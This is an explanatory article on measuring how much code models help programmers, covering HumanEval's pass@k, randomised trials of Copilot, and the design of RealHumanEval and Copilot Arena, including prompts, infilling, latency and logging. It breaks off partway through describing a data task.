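# User studies of code models: measuring how much a language model helps programmers through autocomplete and chat

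## What a benchmark score leaves out

A user study of a code model is an experiment that measures what programmers achieve when they write software with the help of a language model. A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives, based on patterns in a very large body of existing text. If that body contains a lot of source code, the continuation can be working code, and since about 2021 many programmers have had such models in their editors. Developers of models and employers who pay for them want to know how much a particular model helps programmers, and whether the next one will help more.

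The usual way to compare code models is to run them on a static benchmark, which involves no programmers. The benchmark is a fixed set of problems that a model solves alone and a script scores, usually by running tests on the code. The scores are repeatable and inexpensive to compute, and anyone can produce them on the day a model comes out.

### One HumanEval problem

The best-known benchmark of this kind is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, the OpenAI model from which the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot descended. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from the hosting site GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

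Each HumanEval problem comes with a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a plain-English description inside the code), a reference solution and unit tests (7.7 on average). A unit test runs the function on a known input and compares the output with the right answer.

Problem 8, which Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows in full, is one of the easy ones. The function has the name `sum_product` and takes a list of integers. According to the docstring it should return the sum and the product of the list, and for an empty list it should return 0 and 1. The model receives the signature and the docstring and has to generate the rest. Suppose it generates this:

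```
def sum_product(numbers):
    total, product = 0, 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
        product *= n
    return total, product
```

The script runs five tests. The code passes the one for the list [100, 0], which should give 100 and 0, but fails the other four because the product starts at 0 and stays 0 after every multiplication. An attempt counts as correct only if it passes every test, so this one scores zero, the same as gibberish would. Changing the second 0 in the first line of the body to a 1 would make it pass all five.

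The same prompt yields different code on different runs, since a language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 attempts per problem. Their main measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. If c of the n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

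The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. For k = 1 the whole expression simplifies to c/n, the share of correct attempts. This pass@1 is what people usually mean by a model's HumanEval score. Codex scored 28.8% on pass@1 and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem. These scores average over problems of very different difficulty. On three examples in the paper, the chance that a single attempt by Codex would pass was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

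### What the score holds fixed

The docstring of `sum_product` specifies what to return even for an empty list. Programmers at work rarely have such a complete description to give a model. Some of what they want is in their heads, and some is in the code they have written so far. A model that does well on complete descriptions may do much worse on a half-finished file and a vague request, and a benchmark score doesn't show how much worse.

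No one reads the output in a benchmark, either. A programmer who ran the faulty function above would see a product of 0, look at the first line and fix it within seconds, so the attempt would be nearly as useful to them as a correct one. A longer, more plausible wrong answer could take half an hour to debug. Both count as zero in pass@1. Chen and colleagues knew that real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, and they offered the 100-attempt score, pass@100, as an approximation of it. But that approximation depends on having a way to pick out the right attempt, which the tests provide in pass@100. As they pointed out, a person using a model for autocomplete has no tests for the code under the cursor and wants to see only one suggestion.

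The score also leaves out the time a programmer spends writing the request, waiting for the reply, reading it, and deciding whether to trust it. A correct forty-line answer to a question that needed three lines gets a perfect score, but using it may take longer than typing the three lines.

Benchmark scores still give some indication of usefulness, since a model that solves more problems should save programmers more work, other things being equal. How much more has to be measured, and the same gain in score could easily save a lot of work at one point on the scale and almost none at another.

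HumanEval also now barely separates good models from each other. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite it as an example of a saturated benchmark, where the leading models' scores are too close to rank them. They examined 60 benchmarks and put 29 in their two highest bands of saturation, where the gap between the first and fifth models is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, well within the noise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same convergence among top models and adds that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness in practice. A harder benchmark would separate the models for a while, but it still would not include a programmer in the test.

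### Autocomplete and chat

Programmers have mostly used code models through autocomplete and chat. In autocomplete, when the programmer pauses while typing, the model suggests one or more lines of code in grey at the cursor. The programmer can press tab to accept them or keep typing to dismiss them. Copilot began as an autocomplete tool. Editors had offered completions long before, but a tool such as IntelliSense, the default in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, only lists single words that would be valid at that point, whereas Copilot can fill in a whole function. The programmer can steer Copilot by writing a comment that describes what should come next.

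In chat, the programmer writes messages to the model in a side panel, reads the replies and copies over whatever code seems useful. ChatGPT is the familiar example. Chat requires people to put their problem into words, which takes time, but it also lets them ask why something fails. (Coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, came later and leave the programmer with less typing and more checking.)

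A programmer who wants `sum_product` may give the model less information than the benchmark does. If the programmer has typed only the function's name, the autocomplete suggestion will be based on that name, which could also mean a sum of products. In chat, the programmer would probably ask for the sum and product of a list and forget to mention the empty list.

### Preferences and performance

Studies with people can record what they like and what they get done. Measures of what they like include which of two answers they vote for, how helpful they say the assistant was, and the acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed suggestions that they accept. Companies with a product on the market already collect much of this data. Measuring what people get done, such as how many tasks they finish and how quickly, takes an experiment with set tasks and willing participants. A 2023 workshop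 paper, *Simulating Iterative Human-AI Interaction in Programming with LLMs*, explains that such experiments are scarce because they cost too much to repeat whenever a developer changes the model.

Preference is much easier to measure than performance, but the two may not go together. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, had 24 people, nearly all of them university students, do one Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense. The three possible tasks were to edit a data file, extract the links from a web page and draw a scatter plot, with a limit of 20 minutes each and free use of the internet. Afterwards 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot, and they rated its code 6.16 out of 7 for helpfulness, against 4.45 for IntelliSense. But five people failed their task with Copilot and two with IntelliSense. In three of the five Copilot failures, the participant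 had spent a long time debugging wrong code from the model. The average time was about a minute shorter with Copilot, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.53).

With 24 participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in speed, so it does not prove that Copilot saved no time. It does show that participants strongly preferred Copilot even though the researchers could not detect a time saving.

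### Why researchers assign people at random

Suppose a company notices that its Copilot users finish their work sooner than their colleagues do. The users chose the tool, though, and people who take up new tools early may be quicker to begin with, or may have easier work. Write Y(1) for the time a programmer would need with the model and Y(0) for the time the same programmer would need without it, and let D be 1 for those who have the model and 0 for the others. The company's comparison then splits into two parts:

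$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid D{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid D{=}0]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D{=}1]}_{\text{effect of the model}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid D{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid D{=}0]}_{\text{difference without any model}}$$

The second part is the problem, and researchers can't measure it directly because no one can do the same task for the first time twice, once with the model and once without. Random assignment makes it zero on average, because if a coin flip decides who gets the model, D is unrelated to skill, age or enthusiasm. The measured difference between the groups is then the treatment effect, meaning the effect of being in one arm of the study rather than another, plus noise from the random assignment, which shrinks as the groups grow.

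Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment of this type, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. The team, from Microsoft, MIT and Copilot's maker, GitHub, hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot, with the other 50 as the control group. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed twelve tests, and everyone could search the web. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for those who finished within half an hour. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, or 55.8% less time with Copilot.

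That figure was widely repeated, usually without its confidence interval, which runs from 21% to 89%. It is also based only on the 35 people in each arm who completed the task. Random assignment balanced the full arms, but the people who finished may not have been comparable. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain, and a large field experiment at three organisations found one about half as large.

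Peng and colleagues also asked participants how much they thought Copilot had sped them up, or would have if they had used it. The average guess was 35% in both groups. The control group had not used Copilot during the task and had only seen a one-minute video of it, so the agreement suggests that such guesses depend a good deal on general impressions of the tool.

### From one product to several models

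A randomised comparison measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the arms. In Peng's experiment that was Copilot as a whole, including the model, the timing of its suggestions and the way they appear on the screen, so the result does not show how much a better model in the same product would have added. Comparing that experiment with the one by Vaithilingam and colleagues does not help either. Both tested Copilot and found very different gains in speed, but they also differed in participants, tasks, payment and control arms. Testing whether a higher benchmark score means more help for programmers requires several models with different scores, and the same kind of people working on the same tasks through the same interface.

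Early user studies did little to compare one code model with another. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tabulates twelve earlier studies, with between 14 and 1,974 participants. Each tested one model, seven through autocomplete and five through chat. The table omits *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models* (Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2024), which gave 24 programmers both Copilot's autocomplete and a chat assistant that ran on GPT-3. But each model came with its own interface, so a difference between the two could come from the model or the interface.

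The main example from here on is RealHumanEval, a study that Mozannar and colleagues built to fill the gap. They recruited 263 people and gave each 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as possible. They dropped those who completed no task or wrote no code for 15 minutes, which left 243 participants, four fifths of them computer science students. Three arms had autocomplete, from CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b (two sizes of an open model from Meta) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Four had chat, from the conversational versions of those three and from GPT-4o, and one had no model, for a total of seven models and eight arms. The paper's count of seven conditions fits the design before the researchers added GPT-4o. They added that arm after OpenAI released the model and did not randomise it together with the rest. Better-scoring models tended to make people faster, though not in proportion to their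 scores, but this finding dates from 2024 and all of the models are long out of date.

RealHumanEval reuses `sum_product` as its warm-up exercise, but there a person reads the description, and the model receives only what that person types.

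## Putting interchangeable models behind one interface

RealHumanEval runs in a web browser, on a page much like a site for practising programming interviews, with a task description, a code editor, and buttons for running and submitting code. The page sends text to a language model over the internet and displays the reply. To add another arm to the study, the researchers only change which model receives the request. Participants don't have to install anything or own a computer that can run the models, so Mozannar and colleagues could let them take part in their own time.

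Ideally nothing else differs between the arms. In practice some other things change along with the model, and they affect what the comparison means.

The control arm is the easiest to get right. Its participants used the same page as those in the autocomplete arms, without the suggestions, and everyone read a notice beforehand that the interface might not include AI and that this was not a bug. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 recommendations, advises giving the control group the same layout with the AI features disabled, since people might otherwise do better merely because they have a better editor. The chat arms fell a little short of that, because the chat panel took up part of the screen and the control page had nothing in its place. The editor blocked text pasted from outside the site, so control participants could not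 paste in an answer from ChatGPT, though they could have retyped one.

### From a pause in typing to a log entry

Suppose a participant in an autocomplete arm is halfway through the warm-up exercise, `sum_product`, and has written this:

```
def sum_product(numbers):
    total, product = 0, 1
    for n in numbers:

    return total, product
```

The cursor is on the empty line inside the loop. After two seconds without a keystroke, or as soon as the participant presses Ctrl and Enter (Cmd and Enter on a Mac), the page collects the code before the cursor, called the prefix, and the code after it, the suffix. Here the prefix is the first three lines and the suffix is the return statement. The page then adds a line at the very top:

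```
# file is main.py, ONLY CODE IN PYTHON IN THIS FILE
```

This line is a comment, so Python ignores it. It gives the model a hint about the programming language. All three autocomplete models took a single text and continued it, and the two from CodeLlama were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so the hint had to look like part of the file.

The model's continuation appears in grey at the cursor. Ideally it is the two missing lines, `total += n` and `product *= n`. After the participant accepts or dismisses it, the page logs the prefix, the suffix, the suggestion and the decision.

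Mozannar and colleagues ran all the models at a temperature of 1 to get varied responses, so a participant who disliked a suggestion could press the hotkey again and probably get a different one. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, which is a short piece of text such as a word fragment or a symbol. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their computed probabilities.

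RealHumanEval's two-second pause before a suggestion was also a design choice. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visual Studio Code extension that shows users two completions from different models and counts the one they accept as a vote. It waits only half a second. A short wait produces more suggestions, many of them while the programmer is still thinking, but with a long wait a fluent typist sees hardly any. Even with two seconds, one of the most common complaints in RealHumanEval was that suggestions came too often and broke people's train of thought. Every autocomplete arm used the same pause, but it may still have suited some models better than others, since frequent suggestions are more of a nuisance when most of them are wrong.

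### Why the suggestions had random lengths

In the example above the right suggestion is two lines long, but a base model has no good way to stop there. It would go on to write a return statement, then perhaps another function, until something cuts it off. Mozannar and colleagues found that open-source imitations of Copilot each cut suggestions at a different fixed length. In their own pilots, 64 tokens worked well. Suggestions of that length were more likely to be correct and still long enough to be useful.

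For each suggestion, the page drew a length limit at random from a bell curve with a mean of 64 tokens, cut off at 10 and 120, so that later systems could learn from the data when to stop. If the page had instead let the model continue for as long as it was confident, long suggestions would have appeared mostly where the code was predictable, and a high acceptance rate for them would have revealed little about length itself. Because the limit was random, the situations in which it was 30 tokens are on average like those in which it was 100, so anyone with the data can compare the two directly. A confidence rule would also have needed a threshold, and the researchers had no principled way to choose one before they had the data.

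Some participants complained of "fragmented code" and of functions that broke off halfway, while others found the large chunks overwhelming. With a limit of a dozen tokens, a suggestion might end in the middle of its second line, and the participant would then have to finish it or ask again. All three autocomplete arms had the same distribution of lengths, so the comparison among them is reasonably fair. But a product that stops at the end of a statement would probably have helped people more, so the comparison with the control arm probably understates the benefit of autocomplete somewhat.

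### What the chat model received

In the chat arms, the page sent the model each message together with the earlier ones and a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation and that the user does not see. The system prompt instructed every model to act as an expert Python programmer, be helpful, and "return code only in Python". Replies could be up to 512 tokens long, and each code block had a copy button.

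The prompt is slightly ambiguous. It could mean that any code should be in Python, or that the reply should contain only code. The models evidently did not follow the stricter reading, because participants complained of long explanations, and one wanted the assistant to "stick to code only". The 512-token limit makes wordiness worse, since a model that uses 300 tokens on an introduction has only 212 left for the code. The difference in usefulness between two models can therefore be larger or smaller under this prompt and limit than under others.

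The page did not send the model the task description or the contents of the editor, and the instructions told participants so. If someone's function returned a product of 0 and they asked why, the model received the function only if they copied it into the message. Mozannar and colleagues chose this design because in real work the goal is in the programmer's head, and the hidden description was meant to stand in for that. If the model had received the description, a participant could have written "solve this" and copied the answer, and the experiment would have been close to a static benchmark. Because the task was hidden, the measured time includes the work of explaining the problem. Participants kept their explanations short, sending an average of 2.7 messages per task with about 105 characters in each.

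The drawback showed up in the final survey. Participants in both the autocomplete and chat arms complained that the assistant lacked context, about as often with GPT-3.5 as with the weaker models. Several wanted the chat model to receive the current code automatically, along with the latest error and the test that caused it.

In 2024, a chat panel with no access to the programmer's file was a fair imitation of ChatGPT in a browser tab. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a more capable chat in the editor Cursor, where the model can explore the codebase, read documentation, run commands and edit files, and the programmer accepts or rejects the highlighted changes. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to Cursor or Copilot and later published with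 their projects, and used a language model to sort them by purpose. Only 8.5% of the messages supplied information, such as a file to read or a fact about the setup. Another 10.5% asked the assistant to run a command or use some other development tool, which RealHumanEval's chat could not do. Two thirds of the projects had a single contributor, so the figures may not hold for large teams. Still, a study that used RealHumanEval's chat panel today would make participants do a lot of copying and explaining that programmers no longer have to do, and would probably understate how much the assistant helps them.

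Giving the model access to the whole project would fix that but make the models harder to compare. RealHumanEval's page sends one text and receives one text, which any chat model can handle. An assistant that reads the project works in many steps, and the model chooses which files to open, so two models that start from the same request soon have different information. Those choices reflect a real difference between the models. But someone also wrote the assistant's instructions, search function and editing commands, perhaps while testing with one model, and another model may do badly only because they suit it less. The study then measures how well each model works with that tool, and its results may not carry over to another one.

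As a compromise, the page could add the open file and the latest error message to every request, using the same rule for each model, and keep only the task description hidden. The autocomplete arms already sent the open file, because the prefix and suffix together make up the whole file.

### Two variants of each model

Autocomplete and chat arms with the same name used different models. The chat arms used instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on examples of requests and good answers. Mozannar and colleagues used CodeLlama-7b and CodeLlama-34b (with 7 and 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) for autocomplete, and the "instruct" version of each for chat. For GPT-3.5, they used `gpt-3.5-turbo` for chat and `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` for autocomplete. The second is also instruction-tuned, but it continues a text instead of holding a conversation.

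Instruction tuning can change how well a model writes code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports HumanEval scores for all four CodeLlama variants. The small model solved 33.5% of the problems in its base version and 34.8% after instruction tuning, while the large model fell from 48.8% to 41.5%. The gap between the small and large models was therefore 15 points in the autocomplete arms, which used the base versions, but only 7 in the chat arms, which used the instruction-tuned ones, although the models have the same labels in both. This complicates a study of how benchmark scores relate to usefulness, especially because its main results pool the two arms of each model.

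An autocomplete arm and a chat arm with the same label thus differed in the model variant, the information sent, the length limit and the page layout. When one did better than the other, the result applies to the whole combination, not to any single difference.

### Filling in the middle of a file

In the `sum_product` example, the model has to write code that fits between the loop header and the return statement. Ordinary language models are not built for this task, called infilling, because they generate text from left to right and can only continue from the end of their input.

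Rozière and colleagues got around this by rearranging the training text. They cut most documents at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and moved the middle to the end, with special markers at the start of each part. The model still learned to predict the next token from left to right, but by the time it reached the middle it had already processed the suffix. In an editor, the model receives the prefix and the suffix with the same markers and generates the middle.

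Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama to infill, but not the 34-billion version. RealHumanEval used both for autocomplete, and its interface assumed that any autocomplete model could infill. Mozannar and colleagues show two rejected suggestions from CodeLlama-34b that contain stray tags like those used to mark a prefix and a suffix. One suggestion imports packages that the file already imports, and the other trails off into Korean. One would expect such text if the prompt contained tags that the model had never learned to interpret. In the survey, 54% of the responses about this model's autocomplete mentioned missing context, against 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. The researchers discuss the complaint as a lack of context in the suggestions. The missing infilling training is a likely cause. If so, CodeLlama-34b was worse than CodeLlama-7b at autocomplete in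 the study even though it was better at programming.

Limiting Copilot Arena to models with infilling training would have excluded most of the leading models of the time. Popular models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were chat models that had learned to produce text from left to right. Chi and colleagues, who built Copilot Arena, tested nine models on 1,640 infilling problems, which they made by removing random stretches from finished HumanEval solutions. With ordinary prompts, which put the prefix and suffix between tags and asked for the missing part, some models did very poorly. Most of the errors had little to do with programming. Models repeated code already in the file or got the format wrong. In one example, GPT-4o mini's completion produced the line `balance = balance += op`, which is not valid Python.

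Their remedy was to let the models repeat themselves in a controlled way and then trim the result. The prompt tells the model to begin by repeating the last bit of the prefix and to finish by repeating the first bit of the suffix. For `sum_product`, a good reply would be:

```
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
        product *= n
    return total, product
```

A program then removes from the snippet any lines already in the file, here the first and last, and shows the user the two lines in between. This lets the model write an ordinary snippet of code, which chat models are good at, and the repeated lines show where the snippet belongs.

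The table gives the share of infilling problems that each model solved in one attempt, before and after the change. Both measurements used the same template, which puts the prefix first and then the suffix.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Repeat and trim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2.5 | 55.1% | 58.5% |
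| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 16.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4% | 49.0% |

These models are all out of date, but the table still shows the risk of putting several models behind one prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with the ordinary prompt and fifth with the other one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from third to first. Llama 3.1 70B looked useless until the prompt changed. Chi and colleagues tried four templates with each model, and the trick raised the score in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved Gemini models, and in the worst case Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 56.2% to 25.9%.

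Using the same prompt for every model can be unfair, because the choice of prompt can decide which model wins. Researchers can instead look for the best prompt for each model, which is closer to what a company would do before putting a model into a product. This takes more work, and they have to tune the prompts on problems that are not in the study, with about the same effort for each model.

They also compared repeat and trim with native infilling by running DeepSeek Coder, which was trained to infill, both ways in Copilot Arena. On the strength scale they derived from users' votes, where the ten models ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, DeepSeek Coder scored 0.07 with native infilling and 0.06 with repeat and trim. But the provider withdrew the model before the repeat-and-trim version had collected many votes, and that version's confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.15. The two methods could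 be equally good, or repeat and trim could lower the model's rank by several places.

### Models that take different times to answer

Models also differ in speed. In RealHumanEval, a chat reply took about 10 seconds from CodeLlama-34b and about 5 seconds from CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5. Six participants who used CodeLlama-34b said the delay needed improvement, compared with two for one of the other models and one for the other. One of the six said that working from memory was sometimes quicker than waiting.

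Mozannar and colleagues report that the delay did not significantly affect performance. By a rough calculation, at 2.7 messages per task, an extra 5 seconds per reply directly adds about 13 seconds to tasks that took 358 seconds on average, or roughly 4%. A study with about 30 people per arm could not detect an effect that small, but the difference between two good models could easily be no larger.

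Latency, the time between a request and the reply, depends on more than the model. RealHumanEval used CodeLlama models hosted by Together AI and GPT models hosted by OpenAI, so the wait also depended on each company's hardware and how busy it was. The same model might be twice as fast a year later. For a company about to buy an assistant, the delay is part of the product and belongs in the comparison, but researchers who want to know whether better code makes programmers faster would rather keep the delay equal in all arms.

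Developers of commercial autocomplete often choose the model in advance. *AI-Assisted SQL Authoring at Industry Scale* (2024) describes a completion tool for database queries that had to respond within about 200 milliseconds. Its developers started from the smallest of CodeLlama's four sizes, with 7 billion parameters, which they judged the best balance of accuracy and speed. A 34-billion-parameter model would probably have been too slow, however well it scored on HumanEval.

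Copilot Arena equalises the wait within each comparison. It shows two completions at once and holds back the faster one until the slower one is ready, so the user cannot tell which model was quick. The price is that the slower model determines the wait, and users became less likely to accept either completion as the wait grew. Chi and colleagues therefore stopped picking the two models with equal probability. They gave each pair of models a number θ and chose pair a with the probability

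$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\theta_a/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta_b/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all possible pairs, of which there are 45 for ten models. They then adjusted the θ values to make the expected wait as short as possible:

$$\text{expected wait}=\sum_{a} P(a)\,W_a$$

Here W is the average wait for the slower model of the pair, estimated from earlier requests with a log-normal distribution, which allows for occasional very slow replies.

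The constant τ keeps the fastest pair from getting nearly all the requests, which would leave the other models with almost no votes. Suppose there were only three pairs, with θ values of 5, 0 and −5. With τ = 1, the fastest pair would come up 99% of the time. With τ = 10, the three pairs would come up 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. Chi and colleagues set τ between 5 and 10. Compared with picking pairs uniformly, this cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, and each of the ten models still received at least 2,000 votes.

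This method doesn't work when each participant has only one model, as in RealHumanEval, because there is no pair to choose. Researchers could instead hold every reply until a fixed time has passed, which makes the wait equal across models, but as long as the slowest model's. Or they could add a random delay to each reply, much as RealHumanEval randomised suggestion lengths, and estimate the effect of waiting separately from the effect of the model.

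An easier option is to log the delays and correct for them in the analysis. Chi and colleagues added the differences in latency and completion length between the two models to the regression behind their ranking, and the broad tiers of the ranking stayed the same. This correction is much weaker in a study where each person uses only one model. If every reply takes about 10 seconds in one arm and about 5 in another, the regression can't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the model.

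### What the logs contain

For each autocomplete suggestion i, RealHumanEval stored

$$\{(P_i,S_i),\,R_i,\,A_i\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

and for each chat message

$$\{X_i,\,M_i,\,R_i,\,C_i\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

Each field makes different analyses possible later:

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| P, S | Code before and after the cursor | Check whether the model had to infill; send the same situation to another model |
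| R (autocomplete) | The suggestion | Measure length; look for repeated code or the wrong language |
| A | Accepted or not | Compute the acceptance rate |
| X | Code in the editor when the user sent the message | See what the model was missing; study which code leads to which question |
| M | The message, with the chat history | Count and classify requests; see how much of the task people explained |
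| R (chat) | The reply | Measure length and the share of explanation |
| C | How often the user copied code from the reply | Compute the share of replies that people copied from |

The page also saved the whole file every 15 seconds, which let Mozannar and colleagues check whether an accepted suggestion was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds.

Researchers can use the stored prefixes and suffixes to test a newer model in the same situations without recruiting new participants. But the log records only how the participant reacted to the original suggestion. With a better suggestion, the participant might have written a different next line, which would have changed every later entry.

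The tuples, as given in the paper, don't include the time, although the researchers must have recorded times to report delays of 5 and 10 seconds. They also don't include whether the participant pressed the hotkey or merely paused, which the researchers recorded too and which mattered a great deal for acceptance. For each suggestion, a new study should log the time and the trigger, along with the temperature, length limit and exact model version.

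Logging is harder when people work in their own editor. He, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *RECAP* that RealHumanEval makes participants use a constrained interface and do short tasks. They built a Visual Studio Code extension that records Copilot chats during normal work. It saves messages, replies, the model's name and the commands the assistant ran. It also keeps a hidden history of the project, with an entry for every save and more for unsaved changes. To find where code came from, the software compares each change with what the assistant proposed in the previous five minutes and looks for similar lines. If nothing matches, and the change is very large or would have required typing at more than 100 words per minute, the software marks it as probably coming from elsewhere.

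That is a guess, whereas RealHumanEval could count clicks on its own copy button, but He and colleagues get a much longer and more natural record. In their trial, 41 students worked on a two-week project, and the software recorded 2,034 prompts and 8,239 changes to the code. Only 29 had any chat data, because the others had used AI tools outside Copilot's chat, such as ChatGPT in a browser. This would be a serious problem in a randomised comparison of models, because part of each arm would be using a model the researchers had not assigned. *CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar logger that also records when the programmer switches away from the editor, which would at least show how often people leave it.

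### What to freeze and what to report

A study like this takes weeks or months to run, and the models can change during that time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a model update during a study as a threat to its validity and recommends pinning the version, which means requesting the same release of the model throughout. Otherwise, participants in March and May may have used different models under the same name. Mozannar and colleagues give a dated version for the GPT-3.5 chat model, `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, but only the name for GPT-4o, so it is unclear which release participants used. Copilot Arena gives dated versions for most of its commercial models, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

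Pinning works only as long as the provider keeps the version available. Together AI no longer offers the base CodeLlama models that RealHumanEval used for autocomplete. Since Meta published the weights (the models' parameters), another team could run them on its own machines. No one outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-3.5, so if OpenAI retires it, other researchers will have only the logs and prompts to work from. Mozannar and colleagues released both, along with the code for the interface.

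The published prompts have to include all text that the software adds. The RealHumanEval paper prints the system prompt and the comment line for autocomplete, but it does not show how the web interface marked off the prefix and suffix for each model. Readers have to look in the released code for this, and the experience of Copilot Arena suggests that this detail affects the results most.

Temperature matters when comparing the study with a benchmark. CodeLlama's published HumanEval scores come from runs that always selected the most likely token, while RealHumanEval's participants got output sampled at a temperature of 1. The scores therefore describe a somewhat different system from the one participants used. Rerunning the benchmark with the study's prompts and settings would avoid this mismatch, and would cost very little compared with recruiting 243 programmers.

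Average latency for each arm is useful but not enough, because a few very slow replies can annoy people more than a slightly higher average does. Reporting the median latency and the latency of the slowest tenth of replies for each arm, measured in the participant's browser, would let readers judge whether a model lost because of its code or because of the wait.

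## Designing the tasks

The tasks limit how large a difference between models a study can show. If nobody finishes a task during the session, every arm gets the same result, which researchers call a floor effect. If everybody finishes it, the arms can still differ in speed but not in the number of tasks completed, which is a ceiling effect. Short sessions make it hard to find tasks that avoid both.

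The model must not be able to solve the task outright, or participants only have to give it the description. The solution also should not be in the model's training data, because the model may reproduce it and seem more useful than it would be on new work.

Researchers also need a way to check answers without relying on their own judgement, usually unit tests. Participants should not see all the tests, because someone who does can write code that handles only those cases, or give the tests to the model.

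One task is also too few to generalise from. All the freelancers in the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues wrote the same web server, so it doesn't show whether Copilot would have saved them as much time on fixing a bug. But with a fixed number of participants, adding tasks leaves fewer people per task.

### RealHumanEval's 17 tasks

Mozannar and colleagues assembled 17 tasks of three kinds. Nine are algorithmic problems like those in programming interviews. Eight of these come from HumanEval, and the researchers wrote the ninth. Four are data manipulation tasks, in which participants work on tables with the Python library pandas. In the other four, participants edit or complete existing code, such as a calculator or a login system.

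The researchers and some volunteers tried the tasks first, to check that an experienced programmer could solve each one in under 20 minutes. This limit is generous for a 35-minute session, since one task near it would take more than half the time. Participants could skip a task if they hadn't solved it after 10 minutes. Most tasks took much less time than the limit, and participants completed an average of 3.6.

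The researchers also required that no model in the study, nor GPT-4, which was then stronger than most of them, be able to solve all the tasks perfectly. Otherwise, participants might have accepted every suggestion without reading it. The rule applied to the set as a whole, so it still allowed a model to solve 16 of the 17 tasks. GPT-3.5 was already good at algorithmic problems, so the researchers included some that it failed. This slightly disadvantages GPT-3.5 in the comparison, because they did not similarly select problems that the CodeLlama models failed. Its lead over those models may be smaller on these tasks than on others.

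The tasks were unevenly protected against memorised answers. For the editing tasks, the researchers avoided standard exercises, such as an ordinary stack or queue, that the models would have seen in training. The HumanEval problems, however, had been public since 2021. Hiding the task descriptions helped a little, but an autocomplete model still receives the starter code, and a function name such as `even_odd_count` may be enough for it to reproduce a known solution.

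Nobody could do all 17 tasks in 35 minutes, so Mozannar and colleagues made five sets and gave each participant one at random. Every set began with the warm-up, `sum_product`, and then `even_odd_count`, which asks for the number of even and odd digits in an integer. All participants therefore did some identical work, and the rest varied:

| Set | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
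| 1 | algorithm | algorithm | data | editing | algorithm | data | algorithm |
| 2 | algorithm | algorithm | editing | algorithm | algorithm | data | editing |
| 3 | algorithm | algorithm | editing | data | editing | algorithm | algorithm |
| 4 | algorithm | algorithm | editing | algorithm | editing | algorithm | algorithm |
| 5 | algorithm | algorithm | data | data | algorithm | algorithm | algorithm |

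The table leaves out the warm-up. Set 4 has no data tasks and set 5 has no editing tasks. The average participant finished fewer than four tasks, so many never reached the right half of the table, and 12 of the 20 entries in the first four columns are algorithmic tasks. About 49 people had each set, or roughly six in each of the eight arms, which is far too few to compare models on a single task. The sets also differ in difficulty, but random assignment means this adds noise rather than bias. The researchers saw the same trends after adjusting for it.

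### A task without instructions

The data task `table_transform_unnamed1` shows participants an input table and an output table, and they have to write a function that turns the first into the second. In the combined version below, each line is one column of the original tables:

| | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input `col1` | 6 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Input `col2` | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
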